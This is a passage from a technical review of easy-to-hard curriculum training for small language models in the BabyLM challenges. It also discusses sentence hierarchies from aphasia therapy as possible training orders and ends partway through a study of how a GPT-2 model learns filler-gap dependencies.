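Easy-first order scored five points higher than hard-first order on filler-gap dependencies, but Edman and Bylinina see no clear pattern in the differences and do not claim that they are robust. The experiment by Oba and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that simple text prepares a model for long-distance links. Their four-block curriculum based on tree depth lowered accuracy on filler-gap dependencies from 76.4% to 71.9% and on island effects from 45.0% to 33.2%.

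Edman and Bylinina got a much larger improvement by giving the model shorter inputs. A limit of 32 tokens worked best for BLiMP, and they estimate that limiting the input raised scores by 12% on average. If an experimenter sorts sentences by length and feeds them to the model one at a time, any gain might likewise come from the short inputs early in training.

### Ordering whole sources

Opper and colleagues first ranked single lines of text by how common their tokens were, or by a score that also favoured short lines. They then added harder lines to the training pool over four stages of 30,000 steps. Neither curriculum beat random order over three seeds. In preliminary runs, they also tried dropping the easier text at each new stage, which did much worse because the model tended to forget what it had learned.

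Random order already favoured transcribed speech, so they favoured it further by adding the sources to the pool one by one, from the simplest (CHILDES) to the most complex (Wikipedia). CHILDES and film subtitles then supplied 72% of the training examples, up from 60% in random order, while Wikipedia supplied only 0.3%.

To find out whether a curriculum helps more when simple text is scarce, they also built a second corpus of about 10 million tokens. Only 4% of it came from CHILDES, and the rest was half children's books and half Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy on the main BLiMP tasks, with the standard deviation across three seeds:

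| Corpus | Simple sources first | Random order | Complex sources first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM, 10 million words | 74.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 0.9 | 71.9 ± 0.9 |
| Mostly written text | 72.2 ± 0.9 | 70.8 ± 0.4 | not tested |

The curriculum's lead over random order was about one point on the BabyLM corpus, which Opper and colleagues do not consider significant. On the second corpus the lead was slightly larger, as they had predicted, but it did not extend to the five additional tests. The curriculum also changed the mixture of text, raising CHILDES's share of examples from 16% to 26% and lowering Wikipedia's from 32% to 18%. A model trained on the same mixture in random order might have done equally well. Opper and colleagues lean towards this explanation and conclude that what matters is the share of training steps spent on simple speech.

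As in the experiment with short inputs, the format of the training data mattered more than its order. The model scored 73.1% on the main BLiMP tasks when it trained on whole lines, but only 66.0% when it trained on blocks of 32 tokens that could begin or end mid-sentence.

Thoma, Weyers and colleagues (2023) reported a far larger improvement in *CogMemLM*. They divided the 100-million-word corpus into four blocks of roughly equal size, based on the kind of text and their own impression of its difficulty. The first block had children's books and speech to children, and the last had Wikipedia and other written English. They also put a quarter of the film subtitles in each block, assuming that people hear this kind of language at every age.

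The model's vocabulary grew with the difficulty, from 10,000 tokens in the first block to about 40,000 in the last. Its size roughly followed a simple simulation of memory, which kept a list of letter sequences and added 1 to a sequence's score whenever it occurred. After every sentence, the simulation subtracted 0.001 from all the scores and dropped any sequence that reached zero. The model was also trained on three versions of the text, two with extra spaces inside words, such as "be aut if ul" for "beautiful".

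The finished model scored 77.3% on BLiMP, compared with 50.2% for the official RoBERTa baseline, which is about what a model would get by guessing. In the official figures that Opper and colleagues list, RoBERTa averaged about 70% when trained on a tenth of the text, so something probably went wrong when the organisers trained or scored the baseline trained on the full text. The finished model scored only about two points higher than the organisers' GPT-type baseline, OPT, which scored 75%.

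Thoma and colleagues also trained for 100 epochs on each block, whereas the official baselines trained for 20 epochs in total. They had planned further experiments to separate the effects of the curriculum, the growing vocabulary and the altered spacing. Without those experiments, the result doesn't show that the order of the text helped.

### Possible reasons for the failures

Edman and Bylinina suggest five possible explanations for their result: a poor complexity measure, a measure that doesn't suit the training objective, noise in the data, a badly chosen schedule, or no real benefit from ordering text. They illustrate some of these with one example each from the easy end, the middle and the hard end of their ranking.

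The easiest piece consists almost entirely of the word "up". It is simple by any of the six features, but it shares little grammar or vocabulary with the rest of the corpus. An encoder could fill in a hidden word here by copying the next one, so a model learns very little from text like this. This might also be why the reversed curriculum had a lower loss for so long, since even its first third probably included more of the vocabulary that the model needed later.

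At the difficult end of the scale, Edman and Bylinina found fragments of web code, lists and foreign-language passages, which score as difficult because they have rare words and a lot of punctuation. This noise can't be the whole explanation, because Oba and colleagues removed foreign sentences and very long ones, and their curricula still did worse than random order.

There is less evidence on schedules. Edman and Bylinina varied the number of epochs in each phase, and Oba and colleagues varied the number of blocks. Neither change made a curriculum clearly better than random order, but these are small variations on two designs. Oba and colleagues suggest trying other optimisers and other ways of raising the learning rate at the start of training, which nobody in this group of entries tested systematically.

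If order had no effect, forward and reversed curricula should do equally well. Edman and Bylinina found roughly this, with a difference of 0.4 points. Opper and colleagues found a difference of more than two points when ordering whole sources, but their two curricula also gave the model very different amounts of speech and Wikipedia. These results are therefore compatible with order having a small effect or none.

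### The organisers' conclusions

Warstadt and colleagues call the 2023 curricula largely unsuccessful, although some brought modest improvements. They give an award for compelling negative results to CLIMB, which tested several kinds of curriculum against careful baselines. ELC-BERT, which won both text-only tracks, used a modified Transformer and trained for more than 450 epochs on the large corpus and more than 2,000 on the small one.

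Of the models that placed in the top three of any track, only Contextualizer appears in their list of curricula. It won the Loose track, where entrants could add other data such as images or music. It combined pieces of text in 40 different ways to make new training examples. It also trained on one source at a time, but in a new random order in every epoch, so it provides no evidence for training from easy to hard.

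The BabyLM challenges are useful because many teams used the same corpora and tests, and the organisers welcomed papers whatever their results. Failed curricula were therefore more likely to be published than they would be in ordinary journals, since researchers may not bother to write them up.

The ranking is poor evidence about ordering because it compares complete systems. For example, the organisers list Edman and Bylinina's entry among the curricula, but the submitted model had dropped the sorting and kept only the increase in input length. Opper and colleagues submitted a model that grew from one layer to eight as new data sources were added. A high or low score for such an entry could be due to its architecture or the length of its training run rather than its curriculum. The comparisons within each paper are more informative, provided that the baseline differs only in the order of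 its training data.

The 2023 ranking also included only finished models, so an advantage from the first few epochs could easily have disappeared by the end of a run with hundreds of epochs.

According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, the organisers similarly found in 2024 that ordering data by hand did not consistently improve performance. That year's winner, GPT-BERT, was a single network trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one.

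Charpentier and colleagues report that curricula were again the most popular approach in 2025, but the winners again used other methods. One used diffusion, which trains a model to restore text from varying amounts of masking, and another sent words through different specialised parts of the network. A third more often hid the words that were hardest for the model to predict. In the 100-million-word track, the highest-scoring new model averaged 39.0 over all the tests, below the 43.5 of the best version of GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline.

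Their review of the 2025 papers includes one result that supports starting with easy text. When researchers used a large language model to write simplified versions of the training text, models with fewer than 200 million parameters benefited from training on the simple versions first. Models with 300 million to 1 billion parameters did better on later tasks when simple and original text alternated. The review also concludes that selecting examples by their effect on the model, or by how uncertain the model is about them, worked much better than orderings designed by people.

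The 2026 contest adds a multilingual track with English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants who sort text by complexity in that track need a measure that works for all three languages. The sources also differ between languages, since the Dutch corpus has very little transcribed speech, which usually comes first in an English curriculum.

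## Curricula built from theories of how grammar is acquired

A curriculum can also make the task easier without changing the text. For example, the model may at first only have to recognise common words, or only decide whether a missing word is a noun or a verb. In *CLIMB*, Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2023) tried both ideas, as well as sorting the text by difficulty, and found no consistent benefit. Some of the same researchers then based the stages of their curriculum on linguistic theories of how children acquire grammar, and reported gains in several languages.

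### Vocabulary, data and prediction task

CLIMB was an entry in the 10-million-word track of the 2023 BabyLM contest. Diehl Martinez and colleagues trained a small eight-layer encoder, similar to BabyBERTa, for 400,000 steps. They controlled difficulty in three places.

The first was the vocabulary. For the first 25,000 steps, the model could use only 10% of its 8,192 tokens, and the software replaced all others with an "unknown" symbol. The vocabulary then grew until step 350,000, and the model trained with all the tokens for the remaining 50,000 steps. One version released common tokens first. Another released them by word class, starting with nouns, verbs and adjectives and ending with conjunctions and particles, because children learn nouns and verbs early. When only nouns were available, the model would read "the dog chased a cat" as "unknown dog unknown unknown cat". A third combined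 the two rules.

The contest rules didn't allow ready-made software for labelling word classes, so Diehl Martinez and colleagues had an algorithm group words into 30 clusters and named each cluster by hand. No cluster matched adverbs, and the labels for adjectives and particles often differed from those of a standard tagger, so the word-class stages were only approximate.

The second kind of curriculum ordered the training data. One version had six levels, starting with speech addressed to children and ending with Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg books. Others ranked passages by how well either a simple word-frequency model or the model being trained could predict them.

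The third was the prediction task. The easier task was to name only the hidden word's class, either from three options (noun, verb or other) or from ten. Some versions started with this task and switched to predicting words after 12.5% of training. Others ran both tasks in parallel for most or all of training.

### Results against a tuned baseline

The random baseline scored 75.5% on BLiMP. The table compares all 27 curricula with it:

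| Curriculum | Versions | Lowest and highest BLiMP score | Versions above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 6 | 72.1–75.1 | 0 |
| Data order | 8 | 71.9–75.9 | 2 |
| Prediction task | 7 | 73.7–75.8 | 1 |
| Combinations | 6 | 74.1–75.9 | 4 |

The best curriculum scored 0.4 points above the baseline and the worst scored 3.6 points below it. Diehl Martinez and colleagues report one score per version and no variance across seeds, so the small leads could easily be due to chance. If the curricula made no difference, about half of them should have beaten the baseline, but only seven did. The largest gain on any grammar test was 2.2 points on the additional BLiMP tests, from a version that switched from three word classes to ten early in training and predicted words throughout. The same version scored slightly below the baseline on the main BLiMP tests.

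Ordinary design choices had larger effects than the curricula. The study's own baseline scored almost six points higher than the best official baseline, mostly because it used a smaller model and vocabulary. Leaving the text uncleaned raised its score to 76.4%, above every curriculum, and a medium-sized model trained on uncleaned text reached 78.0%.

Some of the better curricula differed little from ordinary training. Models scored 2 to 4 points higher when the pool of data grew logarithmically (fast at first, then slowly) than when it grew at a steady rate. Diehl Martinez and colleagues conclude that difficulty should rise quickly. But training on a pool that fills quickly soon becomes ordinary training, which scored just as well. Similarly, in the version of the prediction task that scored best on BLiMP, the model predicted words and all ten word classes throughout training, with no stages.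 A version that started with word classes and then switched to words scored 73.9%.

One disagreement is about the baseline. Huebner and colleagues got a large gain from never training BabyBERTa to predict visible words, but Diehl Martinez and colleagues did not see this gain in pilot runs. When Padovani and colleagues retested two published BabyBERTa models on Zorro, the one trained this way scored 66% and the other scored 68%.

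### Three theories of grammatical development

In *Less is More*, Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier curricula had failed because their stages were too crude. They turned to theories in the tradition of Noam Chomsky, which describe a sentence as layers. The innermost layer contains the verb and the people or things involved. The next adds tense, often through auxiliary verbs such as "was". The outermost connects the sentence to a larger sentence or to the conversation, and contains complementisers such as "that".

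The theories disagree about the order in which children acquire these layers:

- In the "growing" theories, children start with nouns and verbs and work outwards. They learn to form simple sentences next, and sentences with relative clauses later.
- The "inwards" theory predicts the opposite order. Children begin with interjections and other conversational material, go on to complementisers and then tense, and learn the innermost layer last. It draws on evidence that children use some conversational devices, such as tag questions, very early.
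- "Maximise Minimal Means" (MMM) has children start with broad categories and then refine them. They first distinguish nouns from verbs, then acquire an intermediate set that includes complementisers, and then the categories of tense and aspect. Later distinctions can differ between languages.

### From theory to training schedule

Salhan and colleagues turned each theory into lists of word classes and divided 400,000 training steps into four stages of unequal length. An automatic tagger labelled every word with its class. At each stage, the software hid 40% of the words from the listed classes and 15% of the others. The list for the last stage included every class. The model trained on this task alongside ordinary prediction of hidden words.

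Take the sentence "The children saw that she was hiding under a big table". The table shows which words each stage adds to the list, assuming that MMM's tag for conjunctions covers "that":

| Theory | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | children, saw, hiding, table | the, she, a, big | was, under | that |
| Inwards | none | that | was, under | all other words |
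| MMM | children, saw, hiding, table | the, that, a | she, big | was, under |

In the first stage of the growing curriculum, the model most often has to predict "children", "saw", "hiding" and "table". The software hides an average of 1.6 of these four words and about one of the other seven. In stage 2, the priority words change to "the", "she", "a" and "big", and stage 3 adds "was" and "under". The first stage of the inwards curriculum lists only interjections, symbols and unclassifiable words, so it gives no word in this sentence priority.

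The schedule also changes how many words the model has to predict. At the usual rate of 15%, the software would hide 1.7 of the 11 words on average, but by the last stage of any of these curricula, it hides about 4.4. For an encoder, this increase alone could affect the results, whatever the order of the stages.

### Results in five languages

For French, German, Japanese and Chinese, Salhan and colleagues collected CHILDES speech to children under six and arranged it by age, as others had already done for English. They tested the models on minimal pairs in each language. For English and Chinese, they also built a finer version of MMM, with two more stages based on tags for meanings such as events and tense. The table gives accuracy in percent:

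| Training | English | Japanese | Chinese | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, no curriculum | 64.6 | 55.4 | 48.0 | 70.7 | 59.6 |
| Baseline, no curriculum | 75.5 | 61.2 | 51.3 | **80.0** | 68.8 |
| Growing | 71.1 | 79.3 | 56.2 | 76.2 | 71.1 |
| Inwards | 71.1 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 79.0 | 69.3 |
| MMM | 74.2 | **87.3** | **58.8** | 75.9 | **73.3** |
| Finer MMM | **77.4** | – | 55.0 | – | – |

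The Japanese result is unusual and needs replication. MMM scored 26 points above the baseline and even beat a GPT-2 model trained on about 30 billion words, which scored 78.0% in an earlier study. The two models were trained on different scripts, however, because CHILDES transcribes Japanese in Roman letters. The Japanese test has only 331 pairs, but 26 points is about 86 of them, far too many to attribute to the test's small size. Still, it would be surprising if a model with 8 million parameters had learned this much grammar from speech to children, especially since the test sentences come from articles in a linguistics journal.

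In Chinese, the baseline scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. On one test of reflexive pronouns, it mostly chose feminine forms, so it was right 87% of the time when the answer was feminine and 14% when it was masculine. MMM reversed this bias, scoring 42% and 81%. Because accuracy fell on feminine pronouns, the average rose only from 50% to 62%, despite the 67-point gain on masculine ones. MMM also raised accuracy from about 51% to 61% on classifiers, the words that Chinese puts between a number and a noun.

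No curriculum beat the French baseline. In German, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 4.5 points. Only the finer MMM beat the English baseline, which Salhan and colleagues took from CLIMB instead of training a new one. It beat that baseline, which was trained on cleaned BabyLM text, by 1.9 points. It beat CLIMB's model of the same size trained on uncleaned text by only 0.9 points, and it scored below CLIMB's medium-sized model. Training with the finer curriculum took 25 hours, compared with about 12 for the others.

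The English averages are uncertain. The reported average for the ordinary MMM curriculum is 74.2%, which is below the baseline, but the 12 BLiMP phenomena listed for it average 75.9%, which would put it slightly above. Results also vary widely by phenomenon. Salhan and colleagues highlight ellipsis, where the finer MMM scored 71% and the ordinary one 43%, but the finer version scored 28 points lower on island effects.

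Their comparison of training texts also conflicts with other work. Models trained on speech to children outscored models trained on Wikipedia in every language, with a nine-point lead in both French and German. Padovani and colleagues found the reverse on the same French and German test, CLAMS.

### Whether the theory explains the gains

Salhan and colleagues conclude that a curriculum can outperform ordinary training if it is fine-grained, specific to the language and follows an acquisition theory precisely, but their results give this limited support. They compared a finer and a coarser version in only two languages, and in Chinese the finer one did 3.8 points worse. The largest gain, in Japanese, came from the coarser version. The remaining evidence is from English, where the comparison depends on a borrowed baseline. The finer versions also used tagged text written for or spoken by adults,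 including Wikipedia, so they differed from the coarser ones in more than their stages.

The growing and inwards curricula provide a better test because they follow opposite orders. If it mattered which theory is right, one should have done clearly better than the other. But they scored within three points of each other in all five languages, and in Japanese both beat the baseline by 18 to 20 points. That improvement probably came from something the two curricula share, such as masking more words or giving the model an extra task. Salhan and colleagues don't report a model with the same extra task and 40% masking but no stages, or one with the stages in random order, either of which would help to show whether order matters.

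The curricula also follow the theories only loosely, because they use lists of word classes as a rough substitute for layers of structure. In the growing theory, complementisers such as "that" belong to the third step, but the third stage of the curriculum adds auxiliaries, prepositions and adverbs, and "that" is not added until the fourth. In "Growing Trees", one of the theories behind this curriculum, the verb and tense layers develop together, so "was" should appear in the first stage.

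The paper reports significance tests but no repeated runs with different seeds. The tests compare two trained models across the categories of a test set, such as ellipsis and agreement, so they don't account for variation between runs, and neither do those of Feng and colleagues. Even on these tests, none of the three basic curricula was significantly better than the baseline across languages. All three improved significantly in Japanese, growing and MMM also did in Chinese, and the finer MMM did in English and Chinese.

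Güven and colleagues took their stages from another study by Naama Friedmann, who also co-wrote the Growing Trees paper, but they ordered whole sentences instead of prediction targets. Their developmental order did not help even with questions, which had their own stage. When tested on moving the auxiliary verb to form a question, models trained in this order scored 83.8% (standard deviation 5.5 points across four seeds), compared with 87.7% for models trained on the same sentences in random order.

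Choosing which words to hide also shows little sign of helping. *Lil-Bevo* (2023), another BabyLM entry, targeted words that matter for certain BLiMP tests and found no general improvement.

### Slovak and Chinese

Kriš and Šuppa expected complexity measures to be more useful in Slovak than in English, because Slovak has richer word endings. They ranked text by eight measures. Five were linguistic: average word length, syllables per word, punctuation, conjunctions and prepositions. The other three were the average frequencies of words, tokens and word pairs. They scaled each measure from 0 to 1 and added them up. They scored whole books and web pages, rather than single sentences, to keep the context intact.

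Kriš and Šuppa trained small encoders on a Slovak corpus of 10 million words, 4 million of them from subtitles. Slovak has no collection like CHILDES, so GPT-4o generated the conversations with children. They compared training with no ordering, with the six sources ordered by difficulty, and with all the text ordered by difficulty. They also tried the linguistic and frequency measures separately.

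None of the orderings was significantly better. Accuracy at classifying texts as positive or negative was 90.4% without ordering and between 89.7% and 90.2% with it. On question answering, no model gave the exact answer more than 1.4% of the time, so this test could hardly have detected a benefit. Kriš and Šuppa fine-tuned each model nine times with different settings, but seem to have pretrained each only once.

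They report a significant gain from selecting text by difficulty instead of ordering it. According to their tests, the hardest text improved question answering and the simplest improved sentiment analysis. Their averages contradict this, since the simplest text had the best question-answering score, the hardest had the worst, and neither selection beat random text on sentiment accuracy.

A curriculum did better in the first ChineseBabyLM contest, held in 2026 with a limit of 102 million words and no limit on epochs. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner of the language-understanding track, an encoder with 14 million parameters. It trained for two epochs on sequences of at most 32 tokens, three with a limit of 64 and five with a limit of 128, then 20 on the full corpus. The curriculum raised its average to 61.0, from 59.7 for a similar model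 trained without it. Without that gain, it would have come fourth in the track. The largest improvement was in reading comprehension.

This curriculum uses only length and is not based on a theory of acquisition. Song and colleagues report no spread between seeds, and short inputs can help whatever their order, as Edman and Bylinina found in English. The model came sixth of 18 overall, largely because the contest also tested knowledge of Chinese characters. The overall winner added millions of words of facts about the sound and structure of characters to its training text.

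## Aphasia therapy as a source of training orders

Some people lose much of their grammar after a stroke and relearn part of it in therapy. Therapists choose which sentences patients practise first, and several treatments use a fixed order. Brunato proposes using these orders to rank training data for language models, so that a model trains on simple sentences before complex ones. But in the best-known study behind the proposal, patients learned faster when they started with the hardest sentences.

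Brunato presents the clinical hierarchies as a much more systematic alternative to child-directed speech. Each hierarchy lists explicit sentence types, so an experimenter could search parsed text for them or generate examples from templates. She also suggests using the hierarchies to test models, because existing benchmarks don't arrange examples of a single phenomenon by difficulty. Her paper reports no experiments.

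### Agrammatism

People with agrammatism, a form of Broca's aphasia, speak in short fragments that consist mostly of nouns, verbs and other content words. They often leave out word endings and small words such as "the" and "will".

Until the 1970s, researchers assumed that these patients still understood grammar normally, according to *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia*. Later studies found that many of them misunderstand sentences like "It was the artist who the thief chased". Understanding this sentence requires grammar as well as vocabulary, because either person could chase the other and the person being chased comes first.

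### Mapping Therapy

Mapping Therapy assumes that patients have trouble connecting the roles in an event with positions in a sentence. In "The nurse chases the teacher", the nurse is the agent (the one who acts) and the teacher is the theme (the one affected). The agent comes first in an active sentence, but the theme comes first in a passive one. Elizabeth Rochon and co-workers published a version of the therapy in 2005 with four levels:

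| Level | The patient starts the sentence with | Sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agent | Actives ("The nurse chases the teacher") and subject clefts ("It is the nurse that chases the teacher") |
| 2 | the theme | Passives ("The teacher is chased by the nurse") and object clefts ("It is the teacher that the nurse chases") |
| 3 | either; the therapist identifies both roles | All four |
| 4 | either; the therapist identifies only one role | All four |

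At Level 1, the therapist shows a picture, says it is about chasing, and explains who is chasing whom. The patient then has to make a sentence that starts with "the nurse". At Level 4, the therapist identifies only the agent or only the theme and refers to the other figure as "the other person".

As a curriculum, this would put subject clefts before passives. A measure that counts clauses would put passives first, because a cleft has two clauses and a simple passive has one. Brunato also suggests turning the exercise into an extra training task, in which the model labels agents and themes in increasingly complex sentences.

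### The Syntax Stimulation Program

Nancy Helm-Estabrooks published the Syntax Stimulation Program in 1981. The patient completes short stories, at first by repeating a sentence from the story after a delay, and later without having heard the sentence. The program has eleven sentence types, from easiest to hardest, shown here with invented examples:

| Step | Sentence type | Example |
|---|---|---|
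| 1 | Command without an object | Sit down. |
| 2 | Command with an object | Open the door. |
| 3 | Wh-question | Where is my coat? |
| 4 | Statement with an object | She reads the paper. |
| 5 | Statement without an object | He sleeps. |
| 6 | Comparative | She is taller. |
| 7 | Passive | The window was broken. |
| 8 | Yes–no question | Did you call? |
| 9 | Direct and indirect object | He gives his son a book. |
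| 10 | Embedded sentence | She wants him to stay. |
| 11 | Future | He will travel. |

The order differs considerably from the assessment scales for children. "He will travel" comes last, but it would be at Level 0 on the D-Level scale because it is a simple sentence. Agrammatic speakers tend to drop words like "will", which may be why the future tense is hard for them. This is not a difficulty for a language model, since "will" is among the most common words in its training text. The hierarchy therefore seems to depend more on the patients' disorder than on properties that would also affect a model.

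### Treatment of Underlying Forms

Treatment of Underlying Forms (TUF) teaches patients to build a difficult sentence by rearranging a simple one. Brunato cites a 2005 paper by Cynthia Thompson and Lewis Shapiro as its source, but they had already used it in an experiment that Thompson, Shapiro and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Syntactic Complexity in Treatment of Sentence Deficits*, describe in detail. To teach "Who did the thief chase?", the therapist goes through these steps:

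1. The patient hears the question and points to the matching picture. One picture shows a thief chasing an artist, and the other shows the reverse.
2. The therapist says the corresponding question for the other picture and asks the patient to produce one for the target picture. If the patient succeeds, they go on to the next item.
3. If not, the therapist lays out four cards: "the thief", "did", "chase" and "the artist". The patient identifies the action, the person chasing and the person being chased.
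4. The therapist replaces "the artist" with "who", swaps "did" and "the thief", and moves "who" to the front.
5. The therapist puts the cards back in their original order, and the patient builds the question. They then repeat the first two steps.

The treatment is based on the linguistic idea of movement, in which "who" starts as the object of "chase" and moves to the front of its clause. This leaves a gap after the verb, creating a filler-gap dependency.

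### The 2003 experiment

Thompson and colleagues wanted to know which sentences to teach first. They compared three types that all involve the same movement:

| Type | Example | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Who-question | Who did the artist chase? | 5 |
| Object cleft | It was the thief who the artist chased. | 8 |
| Object relative | The man saw the thief who the artist chased. | 9 |

The cleft and the object relative are more complex than the who-question because "who" moves within an embedded clause rather than the main clause. Thompson and colleagues ranked the object relative as the most complex because its main clause has a real subject, "the man", whereas the "it" in a cleft has no meaning of its own.

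Four patients took part, between one and eleven years after their strokes. Two started with object relatives. The other two started with who-questions, then went on to object clefts and finally object relatives. The patients had two two-hour sessions a week. The researchers regularly tested them on 20 sentences of each type, using the same nouns and verbs throughout, so the tests measured transfer to new structures, not to new words. In the first test, no patient produced a correct sentence.

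| Patient | Started with | Sessions in total | Transfer to harder or easier types | Errors in the last test (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R.M. | Object relatives | 10 | Clefts and who-questions improved | 14 |
| D.L. | Object relatives | 6 | Clefts and who-questions improved | 3 |
| H.R. | Who-questions | 20 | None | 0 |
| K.G. | Who-questions | 26 | None | 6 |

By the end of treatment, R.M. produced 80% of who-questions correctly without having practised them, and D.L. was close to 100% on all three types. H.R. and K.G. learned who-questions but made no progress on clefts or object relatives until they practised each one directly.

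The order mainly changed how much therapy the patients needed. The two who started with who-questions made no more errors at the end than the other two, but they had two to four times as many sessions. Part of this difference comes from the design, which allowed ten sessions for transfer to appear before moving on to the next type. All four patients used longer utterances and more grammatical sentences when they retold Cinderella after treatment.

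Practice with easier sentences did not seem to speed up learning of object relatives. H.R., who had already learned the other two types, took three sessions to reach 80% on object relatives. D.L. and R.M., who started with object relatives, took three and four sessions. The comparison includes only three people, but it conflicts with the main reason for an easy-to-hard curriculum.

The results for comprehension were less clear. While H.R. and K.G. were practising who-questions, they also got better at understanding clefts and object relatives. Like comprehension tests, minimal-pair tests don't require a language model to produce sentences, so they might not show the difference that Thompson and colleagues found in production.

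### The Complexity Account of Treatment Efficacy

Thompson and colleagues generalised their results into the Complexity Account of Treatment Efficacy. Under this account, training on complex structures improves simpler ones if the processes needed for the simpler structures are a subset of those needed for the complex ones. Object relatives require movement and an embedded clause, while who-questions require only movement. Practising object relatives should therefore help with who-questions, but practising who-questions doesn't train embedding.

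The subset condition limits the claim. In earlier studies by the same group, patients who practised object clefts did not improve on passives, which linguists in this tradition analyse as involving a different kind of movement. This is also evidence against the simpler explanation that practising long sentences improves language in general. The clefts and passives were about the same length, so general practice should have helped with both.

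Across several studies, including this one, the group had trained 17 patients on these kinds of sentences. Seven of the ten who practised the more complex structures improved on who-questions. Only one of the seven who practised who-questions improved on the more complex structures. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p = 0.05, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

Later reviews disagree about how well such treatment generalises. *Neuroplasticity of Language Networks in Aphasia* treats complexity as a general principle of therapy, with examples from vocabulary. Practising unusual members of a category, such as "chicken" for birds, helps patients name typical ones like "robin", and practising abstract words like "justice" helps with related concrete words like "jury". Hickin and Cruice (2021) reviewed 33 studies of sentence treatments in *A Systematically Conducted Scoping Review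 of the Evidence and Fidelity of Treatments*. Most patients got better at the sentences they practised, but generalisation was mixed. The evidence on TUF in particular is still limited. A meta-analysis by Swiderski, Quique and colleagues (2021) covered 13 studies with 46 patients in all.

The ranking itself has some independent support. In *Comprehension of Complex Sentences in the Persian-Speaking Patients With Aphasia*, six patients understood 53% of clefts but only 31% of relative clauses. It is less certain that movement explains such differences. *Lesion-symptom Mapping of Acceptability Judgments in Chronic Poststroke Aphasia* cites several studies in which people with agrammatism also struggled with sentences that do not seem to involve movement. If something other than movement makes sentences hard for them, a curriculum based on movement may misrank other kinds of sentence.

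### Easy first or hard first for a language model

Brunato acknowledges that the complexity account favours the opposite order from an ordinary curriculum. She uses the clinical results only as evidence that sentence types can be ranked by complexity, and does not try to settle which therapy works best. A ranking can be used in either direction, and many pretraining studies already include a reversed curriculum as a comparison.

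However, the main evidence for this ranking is that learning transferred from hard sentences to easy ones but not from easy ones to hard ones. If language models show the same pattern, starting with the easier who-questions wastes training. If they don't, there is less reason to think the clinical ranking describes what is difficult for a model.

The best argument for starting with easy sentences is that the patients had spoken English all their lives before their strokes, and a therapist explained each step with cards and pictures. An untrained model first has to learn that "chase" is a verb, and it may learn this more easily from short sentences, as Elman argued. Hard sentences might be useful only once the model knows the basics.

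Therapy can also be less explicit. *Cross‐Modality Treatment Generalization in Sentence Comprehension in Aphasia* tested structural priming, in which people tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered. Priming is somewhat closer to how a language model learns, because nobody explains the grammar. Patients who practiced producing sentences became faster at understanding them, but not reliably more accurate.

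Some evidence suggests that starting with hard material also helps learners who are not recovering from brain damage. Thompson and colleagues cite studies in which students of English who were taught object relatives also improved on easier relative clauses, and children with speech-sound disorders benefited from practising complex sounds first. They also cite a 1996 computer simulation by David Plaut, in which a damaged neural network relearned categories of words better from unusual examples than from typical ones. Like the patients, however, Plaut's network had the advantage of having learned the words before the damage.

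The evidence from small language models is mixed. Güven and colleagues found that simple sentences transferred worst, which fits the complexity account. But the account also predicts that complex constructions will help with simpler ones, and in their experiment they helped mostly with other complex ones.

### A three-stage curriculum

An experimenter could test both predictions with the three sentence types from the 2003 experiment. Combining 100 nouns for people with 50 verbs gives 100 × 99 × 50 = 495,000 sentences of each type. Random samples of 100,000 sentences of each type would together contain about 2.2 million words. One model would train on who-questions, then object clefts, then object relatives. A second would train in the reverse order, and a baseline model would train on all three types shuffled together.

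All the models would also need ordinary text with these three types removed, or the models would learn those types outside the curriculum. The text should include active sentences, so that the models learn that "chase" normally has an object. It should also include yes–no questions, which, like who-questions, put "did" before the subject. Object relatives don't show this order. Thompson and colleagues mention the difference but consider it a smaller problem for patients than the movement of "who". Without examples from another source, the subset condition would not hold for an untrained model.

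The most useful test would come after the first stage, when each curriculum model has seen only one of the three types. Scores at the end of training would be less informative, because all the models would have seen all three. According to the complexity account, the model trained on object relatives should also do well on clefts and who-questions, while the model trained on who-questions should do well only on those. If learning easy sentences helps a model learn hard ones, a model that has already learned who-questions and clefts should need fewer examples to learn object relatives than a model that starts with object relatives.

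The tests should use nouns and verbs that did not appear together in the training sentences. A model that has learned the dependency should assign a higher probability to a question mark than to another noun phrase after "Who did the artist chase", and the reverse after "Did the artist chase". The same comparison for clefts and object relatives would use "who the artist chased" and the plain active "the artist chased".

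Two controls would help interpret the results. None of the three stages should improve performance on passives, so an improvement there would suggest a general effect of training. Sentence length is a more serious problem, since sorting by length would put the three types in the same order. To check for this, another pair of models could train on plain sentences of five, eight and nine words, one in ascending order and the other in descending order. If these models showed the same differences on the tests, movement and embedding would not explain the result.

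Such an experiment would be easier to control than a clinical one. *Treatment of sentence production in German agrammatism* (Stadie, Schroeder and colleagues, 2005) used a cross-over design in which seven patients practised both object relatives and who-questions. This reduces the effect of differences between patients, but a person who has learned one sentence type can't return to their starting point before practising the other. With a language model, an experimenter can train identical copies, one in each order, and repeat the comparison with several seeds.

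### Filler-gap learning in a small model

*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) examines whether a GPT-2 model trained on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus learns one general mechanism for filler-gap dependencies or a separate one for each construction. Using checkpoints of the model, it compares wh-questions, which are common, with topicalisation, as in "The author, the teacher liked", which is very rare in speech to children.

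They used a method that changes the model's internal activations and checks whether its predictions change. Take "Who did the teacher like" and "Did the teacher like". The model should continue the first with a question mark and the second with a word such as "him". The method searches for a direction **a** in the activations that represents whether the sentence has a filler. It then copies that part of the activations from the sentence with a filler (the source) to the one without (the base):

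h_new = h_base + **aa**ᵀ(h_source − h_base).

If the model now predicts a question mark after "Did the teacher like", the direction affects how it handles the gap. Desai and Nair measured the change in log odds between the two continuations. With natural logarithms, a change of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20, and a change of 8 by about 3,000.

The effect was only about 0.8 after 1 million tokens of training and about 3 after 10 million. It exceeded 8 after roughly 50 million. The table shows the effect after 100 million tokens:

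| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
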